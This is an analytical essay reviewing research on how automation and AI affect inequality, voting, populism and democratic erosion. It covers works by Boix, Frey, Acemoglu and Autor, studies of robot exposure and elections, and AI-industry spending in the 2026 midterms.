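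The political scientists Torben Iversen and David Soskice challenged that order in a 2020 review of Boix's book in *Perspectives on Politics*. They argued that governments made the knowledge economy possible through reforms, so it wasn't a shock to which governments merely reacted. They had developed this idea in their book *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), where the reforms include more open markets and a large expansion of higher education.

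The history of computing gives them some support. The Pentagon funded the research network that became the basis of the internet. American antitrust policy forced IBM to sell software separately from hardware and broke up the telephone company AT&T. Frey considers these antitrust actions the key reason the computer revolution happened in the United States. Boix also credits twentieth-century voters with supporting antitrust laws and a restrictive patent system, which prevented the first firms in an industry from shutting out later ones. So politics already affects innovation in his account, though mainly by keeping markets competitive.

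Boix's position is stronger for any single country. Computers spread through all the rich democracies, whatever their governments' policies, and Denmark or Belgium could not have chosen a world without microprocessors. But the rich democracies used similar machines and ended up with very different levels of inequality. Boix concedes in a footnote that deregulation may have contributed to the rise in inequality. Technology can explain why so many countries came under pressure at about the same time, but differences in policy must explain much of the variation in inequality that followed.

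### Votes, wealth and the amount of automation

Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025) formally model the question of power in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*. Automation can raise output but reduces the labour share, so how much automation a household wants depends on whether its income comes mostly from work or from capital.

Suppose output per household is 100 and the labour share is 60%. A typical household earns the average wage, 60, and owns a fifth of the average amount of capital, which brings in 8. A rich household earns the same wage but owns five times the average amount of capital.

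| Automation | Output | Labour share | Typical household | Rich household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 100 | 60% | 68 | 260 |
| Medium | 105 | 55% | 67.2 | 294 |
| High | 103 | 50% | 61.8 | 309 |

In the model of Jacobs and Zamparelli, the typical household prefers low automation, although medium automation would raise output. The rich household prefers high automation because it raises profits, even though it lowers output. Competitive markets produce the level of automation that maximizes output. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, majority voting leads to less automation than the market level, and one dollar, one vote may lead to more. Greater concentration of wealth widens both gaps. Using American data, they find that changing the political system could shift the labour share substantially.

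The result for majority voting resembles Frey's trap, but voters aren't necessarily making a mistake. Under plausible conditions, the market produces more automation than is best for social welfare, so some restraint could leave society better off even if it lowers output. The result for rule by wealth supports Acemoglu's view that the distribution of power affects which machines a society uses.

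American policy seems very different from what the majority chooses in this model. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the tax code burdens firms that hire people much more heavily than firms that invest in algorithms to automate work. That could reflect the influence of the wealthy, but governments also have other reasons to encourage investment, and voters rarely decide on automation directly.

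Voters may also accept more automation if they can share the proceeds. In the table, when automation moves from low to medium, the typical household loses 0.8 and the rich one gains 34, so a small transfer would change the typical household's vote. A model by Roy and Saha, which Acemoglu and colleagues summarize, has two possible outcomes under democracy: as much automation as possible with redistribution, or moderate automation without it. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Kreamer finds that a majority of workers would eventually tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income. Both results are close to Boix's hope that elections will produce compensation.

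Acemoglu's latest work is much more pessimistic about whether the owners of capital would accept this. *Automation and Repression* models an economy in which workers are more likely to revolt as the gap between profits and wages grows, and each firm ignores the effect of its own machines on that risk. A government acting for all capital owners can limit automation, redistribute income to prevent revolt, or repress the workers. Repression costs a fixed share of output, since it requires an army and police whatever the level of automation, while the cost of redistribution rises as the labour share falls.

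Suppose repression costs 10% of output. If redistributing 4% would prevent a revolt, the government will redistribute. If further automation raises the necessary transfers to 12%, repression becomes the cheaper option. Once the government relies on repression, it can allow still more automation. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, an economy that keeps accumulating capital ends up with repression. If it begins as a democracy, the owners of capital eventually support a coup.

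Here growth makes the rich less tolerant of elections, because more capital leads to more automation and greater demands from workers. Boix forecasts nearly the opposite, that growth will make the rich more tolerant. The long-run result is the same even if firms can create new tasks for people, so better technology alone may not be enough if capital owners control the state.

The model shows that automation could destroy a rich democracy, but not that this is likely. Boix found no case of a rich democracy breaking down, and the historical cases that Acemoglu and colleagues cite are mixed. The Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

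### Four sets of remedies

Since Boix thinks technology determines which workers are in demand, he wants to change the supply of workers. His first proposal is more and better education, to move people out of routine jobs. In his view, schools could prepare almost anyone for the jobs of the twentieth century, but if future jobs require very high skills, differences in natural talent will matter more and education will do less to even out incomes.

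If AI creates a permanently unemployed class, Boix would give every person some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. People could spend only the returns on this "universal basic capital", and only as adults. He prefers it to a universal basic income, which he thinks could discourage work and schooling, let employers pay lower wages, and anger voters with permanent jobs. His antitrust and campaign finance proposals are meant to keep politicians responsive enough to adopt such policies.

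Frey wants to help people who lose from automation so that they will let it continue. He recommends wage insurance, which in one of his examples would cover part of the $17,150 a year that a truck driver earning $41,340 loses by becoming a janitor earning $24,190. He also recommends tax credits for low earners, vouchers for people who need to move, early childhood education, and fewer zoning restrictions and barriers to changing jobs. He rejects a basic income because work gives people status, skills and friendships as well as money.

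Autor is more hopeful about what AI could do for workers in the middle. In 2024 he argued that it could let people without elite qualifications do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other experts. His joint proposal with Acemoglu and Johnson similarly suggests that public health insurance could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. All three expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it is too unreliable to act alone in most important work. That argument is already weaker in software, where AI agents complete long tasks with little supervision.

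The joint paper sets out nine policy directions, including research grants, equal taxation of labour and machines, stronger antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers in how firms use AI, and protection against firms that train AI on their employees' expertise. It proposes starting with health care and education, where the state has most influence as a buyer. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of American health spending. A 2009 law provides a precedent, as it used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records. The share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But the government was promoting a product that already existed, which is easier than influencing what AI companies invent.

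The economist Joshua Gans objects in *WTF is pro worker AI* that it isn't clear what "pro-worker AI" means. In Autor's own example, an AI tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job is good for the nurse but may reduce the doctor's pay. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they count only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, doubts that governments can steer technology at all, because its effects depend on millions of business decisions. That is a serious problem for proposals that require officials to pick particular inventions, but less so for tax reform, which only requires them to stop favouring machines.

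The authors disagree most clearly about taxes on machines. Boix would use a robot tax to raise money for people who have already lost their jobs to AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want to tax labour and machines equally so that firms have less reason to replace workers. Frey and Rahbari mention proposals to slow automation with robot taxes as a sign that "the Luddite impulse could return".

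## From lost jobs to votes and democratic erosion: what the evidence shows

Frey feared that displaced workers would use their votes to stop machines. Most of the evidence points to a less direct reaction, in which people who lose from automation trust politicians less, stay home on election day, or vote for populists who talk mainly about trade and immigration. Whether this damages democratic institutions is a separate question, since courts can remain independent even when voters are furious. Researchers have fairly good evidence that automation affects votes, weaker evidence on distrust, and very little directly about democratic erosion.

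### Distrust and abstention

In the late 1950s almost 80% of Americans thought that politicians cared about their opinions. By 2023, Boix reports, only 20% did, and in France, Germany and the United Kingdom the figure was 10% to 15%. Abstention in Europe nearly doubled, to a third of the electorate by the late 2000s. Until 1970, 70% of western Europe's whole electorate voted for mainstream parties. By 2010 only 45% did.

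Boix argues that discontented voters at first abstained, and turned to populist parties only after the 2008 financial crisis. Both conservative and social democratic parties had stayed committed to globalization, so unhappy voters had no large party to turn to. His figures roughly fit this. If abstention rose from about 17% to 33%, it accounts for some 16 of the 25 points that mainstream parties lost. The other nine went to smaller parties, so some voters had switched before the populist surge. By 2023 nearly a quarter of European voters were voting for the far right or the far left.

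These national figures don't show who stopped voting or why. Americans' trust in government also fell steeply during the Vietnam War and Watergate, before computers had displaced many workers, so automation can't explain the whole decline. Data on individuals are more helpful. *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2025) cites González-Rostani's earlier finding that European workers exposed to automation are less likely to vote, protest or feel close to a party. It also cites research showing that robots contributed to the decline of European trade unions, which used to bring many of these workers into politics.

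### Robots, imports and votes

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They calculated robot exposure for 2011 to 2015, using a method similar to Acemoglu and Restrepo's. They then compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. The Republican share rose 2.0 percentage points more for each additional robot per thousand workers. Controlling for education, race, age, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced this to 0.5 points.

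Some unobserved local shock could have increased both robot adoption and support for Trump in the same places. To reduce this risk, Frey and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1980, which raised the estimate to 1.3 points. They also used European instead of American robot adoption, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had. But with all the controls included, European adoption hardly predicted American exposure, and the estimate (6.8 points, with a standard error of 5.9) is too imprecise to be useful.

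They then used the 1.3-point estimate to recalculate the election with slower growth in robot exposure.

| Growth in robot exposure | States that switch to Clinton | Electoral votes, Trump | Electoral votes, Clinton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual | none | 306 | 232 |
| 10% lower | Michigan | 290 | 248 |
| 75% lower | Michigan, Wisconsin | 280 | 258 |
| 95% lower | Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania | 260 | 278 |

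Clinton wins only in the last row, where she takes Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote. The result also depends heavily on which estimate is right. With the 0.5-point figure, a 95% reduction would switch only Michigan, and Trump would still win by 290 to 248. In an election this close, anything that moved three states by a point could have changed the winner. The study provides good evidence that robots helped Trump somewhat, but much weaker evidence that he won because of them.

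David Autor's main evidence on politics concerns import competition rather than automation. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi compared American areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. Between 2000 and 2016, majority-white counties exposed to this competition became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while exposed majority-minority counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both. In presidential elections, exposed counties shifted towards the Republicans.

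This research shows that losing factory jobs to foreign competition can polarize politics, but not that losing them to machines has the same effect. When Frey and colleagues added controls for Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs, their estimate for robots hardly changed, which suggests that robots had a separate effect.

Results from western Europe are similar. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, rather than from their current job, because automation may already have pushed them out of a better one. People whose likely jobs were easier to automate were more inclined to vote for the radical right, especially where robot adoption was fast.

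Most of this research concerns factories. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, point out that more than 70% of the robots in the standard data are in the car industry. They also criticize the field for neglecting the people who gain from new technology. In their review, routine workers disproportionately support populist parties, but a larger group benefits from digital technology and supports the political status quo. They therefore expect a smaller electoral backlash than many people assume.

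AI may so far have helped the Democrats in American elections. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) used millions of job advertisements to measure AI hiring in each county, relative to the number of unemployed people. In counties where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more, the Democratic vote share in 2024 was 3.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. They attribute this to moderates who rewarded President Biden's party for a good local economy and to educated newcomers who already leaned left.

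An effect of 3.4 points seems very large for a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI. AI firms also tend to hire in places with many graduates, whose politics may have been changing for other reasons. In any case, the study covers a period when AI was creating local jobs, and voters may react differently if it starts to remove them.

### American robots in Mexico

Boix and colleagues test his theory most directly in Mexico, a poorer country, by asking what happens there when American factories buy robots. In 2024, 83% of Mexico's exports went to the United States. Many of its northern towns grew by doing assembly work that American firms had moved abroad, and robots in the United States can do some of that work instead.

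The study adapts Acemoglu and Restrepo's method, following an earlier paper by Marius Faber. It measures each Mexican labour market's exposure to American robots by counting only the workers who made exports in 1990 and using the growth of robots in the same American industries, with more weight given to industries that relied on Mexican inputs. Exposure is high in a town that made parts for American carmakers and zero in one that sold only within Mexico. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Boix and colleagues used European robot adoption to isolate the effect of technology, in their case with data from nine countries.

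Across 1,802 observations, areas with more exposure to American robots had more homicides and more drug crime. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.25 more homicides per 10,000 people, only about 4% of the standard deviation in homicide rates. The effect on drug crime was larger, at 28% of a standard deviation, but statistically weaker. Property crime didn't rise. Boix and colleagues conclude that some displaced workers took jobs with criminal organizations that were recruiting, rather than turning to crime out of despair.

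Claudia Sheinbaum, the presidential candidate of the left-populist party Morena, also did better in exposed areas in 2024. Each additional unit of exposure raised her vote share by 0.8 percentage points. Strikes became less common in the same areas, which Boix and colleagues interpret as a sign that workers had given up on organized labour before turning to populism.

By contrast, areas more exposed to robots inside Mexico had fewer homicides, and employment there rose, probably because automated Mexican factories could export more. These areas also voted somewhat more for Sheinbaum, although this result is only marginally significant. If exposure to robots is associated with votes for the left whether the robots reduce employment or raise it, lost jobs may not fully explain those votes.

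The choice of the 2024 election raises another doubt. Boix and colleagues preferred it to 2018, when Morena first won the presidency, because a vote for Morena in 2018 could have been a vote against the government of the day. But Morena was in government by 2024, and its supporters may have been rewarding it for higher minimum wages and cash transfers, which looks more like re-equilibration than a revolt against the establishment. Sheinbaum also won by more than 30 points, so robots can't have changed who won.

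Similar shocks helped the right in the United States and Europe. Boix and colleagues attribute the difference from Latin America to what politicians could offer voters. Latin America already had a strong tradition of left-wing populism, and a campaign against immigration makes little sense in a country that many workers leave. In their account, technology can create a large group of angry workers, but parties and national history determine which politicians those workers support.

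### Machines, trade or culture?

Boix acknowledges that many scholars don't blame technology for the political troubles of recent decades. Some, following Ronald Rogowski, emphasize trade, which hurts workers in industries that can't compete. Yotam Margalit and colleagues emphasize cultural discomfort from causes such as immigration and the weakening of communities and shared morals.

Boix replies that technological change caused globalization by making transport and communication cheaper. The Mexican study partly supports him, since American robots affected Mexican workers through trade. But container ships and the internet only made globalization possible. Governments chose to cut tariffs in the North American Free Trade Agreement and to admit China to the World Trade Organization. Boix's reply also stretches the meaning of technology. If the term includes everything that cheap transport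 made possible, the claim that technology contributes to populism is more plausible, but it is much less informative about automation.

It is hard to separate these causes by asking voters, because they may sincerely blame the wrong one. Someone who lost work to a robot might blame immigration, for example. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016 and promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which machines had taken. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons workers might overlook automation: it is gradual and hard to see, people find it easier to blame an outside group than a process, and politicians gain more from attacking trade or immigration.

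This makes surveys about immigration weak evidence against Boix, but it can also become an excuse for ignoring what voters say. The studies of robot exposure are more convincing because they don't depend on voters' explanations. They show that automation contributed to populism in places exposed to robots, but the effects are modest, so trade and culture could also have contributed substantially.

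### Do angry voters erode democracy?

Of the four main authors, Boix has written most directly about whether rich democracies will survive automation. Autor's main political study covers only elections and polarization. Frey worries more about whether voters will let innovation continue than about whether governments will respect the courts. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson devote a chapter of *Power and Progress* to how digital surveillance and advertising-funded social media weaken democracy, which can happen without job losses. In Acemoglu's recent model of repression, automation can lead to the end of democracy, but the model is theoretical and describes a coup rather than gradual erosion.

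In 2023 Boix wrote that there was "little evidence of democratic reversals in developed countries". Besides Treisman's estimates of the risk of breakdown, he cited work by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who doubted that democracy was declining worldwide. Most of the evidence for a decline comes from expert ratings, and Little and Meng argued that experts may have become gloomier. More objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, had changed little.

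Newer ratings make that position harder to defend, at least for the United States. Nord and colleagues put American democracy in 2025 back at its 1965 level. Democracy for the average citizen of western Europe and North America fell to its lowest level in more than 50 years, mainly because of the United States. Nord and colleagues also added the United Kingdom, Italy, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia to their list of declining countries.

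Little and Meng's objection still applies because these are expert ratings, but it is less persuasive here. American scores for checks on the president fell sharply in a single year while scores for elections stayed stable, and experts who had merely become more pessimistic would probably have lowered both. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that the ratings still class the United States as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, so they do not contradict Boix's forecast about breakdown.

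Inequality is the most plausible link between automation and democratic erosion. In Rau and Stokes's data, moving from the median level of inequality to the 75th percentile raises the risk of erosion more than twice as much as moving from the median income to the 25th percentile. South Africa, the most unequal democracy they studied, had a 31% risk of being in a spell of erosion in a given year. Unequal democracies were vulnerable even if they were old. Rau and Stokes suggest that inequality polarizes voters and makes them cynical about institutions, so fewer object when a leader attacks those institutions.

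Even so, we can't simply combine these findings with the research on automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain differences in pay between groups of American workers, while Rau and Stokes compare income inequality across countries after taxes and benefits, which can make incomes much more equal than pay. Sweden and Denmark are among the heaviest users of industrial robots and have some of the highest democracy ratings in the world. This fits Boix's view that compensation can protect democracy from technological shocks.

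Other cases fit less well. Slovakia and Slovenia have some of the most equal incomes in Europe, yet both are now on the list of declining democracies. Schechtl (2025) calls research on inequality and erosion inconclusive, partly because most of it compares countries that differ in many other ways. Automation's effect on erosion is hard to test directly for a similar reason. Studies of votes can compare towns with different exposure to robots, but courts and legislatures mostly belong to the whole country, so this method can't easily measure erosion.

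Democratic erosion also requires politicians who weaken democracy. Larry Bartels, another scholar whom Boix cites, argues that European leaders dismantle democracy without much demand from the public. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Susan Stokes gives voters a larger role. In her account, people whom economic change had left behind became receptive to populists who told them that the old elites didn't care. Automation could then make more voters receptive to populists without explaining why only some populists attack the courts after winning.

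### Fear of AI

AI could affect attitudes to democracy before it takes many jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents expected AI to replace jobs rather than create them, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy.

To test whether the belief causes the dissatisfaction, they ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace labour and others that it would create work. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI. The effect may not last, since participants answered just after reading, but the experiments show that expectations alone can have some effect.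 In a statement from LMU, a university in Munich, Granulo suggested that telling people democratic choices could still shape the future of AI might have the opposite effect.

A larger experiment also found that political messages about AI can discourage political action. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition. A pessimistic message about AI and automation raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But optimistic and balanced messages reduced willingness to sign by about three points, and political messages overall reduced mobilization.

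The messages also reduced polarization. People who started out hopeful reacted more to the pessimistic message, and people who started out worried reacted more to the optimistic one. Of those who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced version. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have said so little about AI.

This has mixed implications for Boix's theory. A public that isn't polarized over AI should find it easier to agree on compensation. But if worried people don't vote, re-equilibration may not work for them, as seems to have happened before 2008, when abstention rose and mainstream parties barely changed course.

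### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Boix also worries that the winners from automation will buy enough influence to block what the majority wants. AI investors and executives have started to spend enough on politics to make this a practical concern. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, which it planned to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

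The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sums are small beside the billions of dollars spent on American midterms, though they can matter a great deal in a single primary. The spending shows that AI wealth is entering politics, as Boix expected, but it doesn't show that this wealth can overrule voters. A better test would be whether candidates who propose to tax or regulate AI lose in districts where most voters agree with them.
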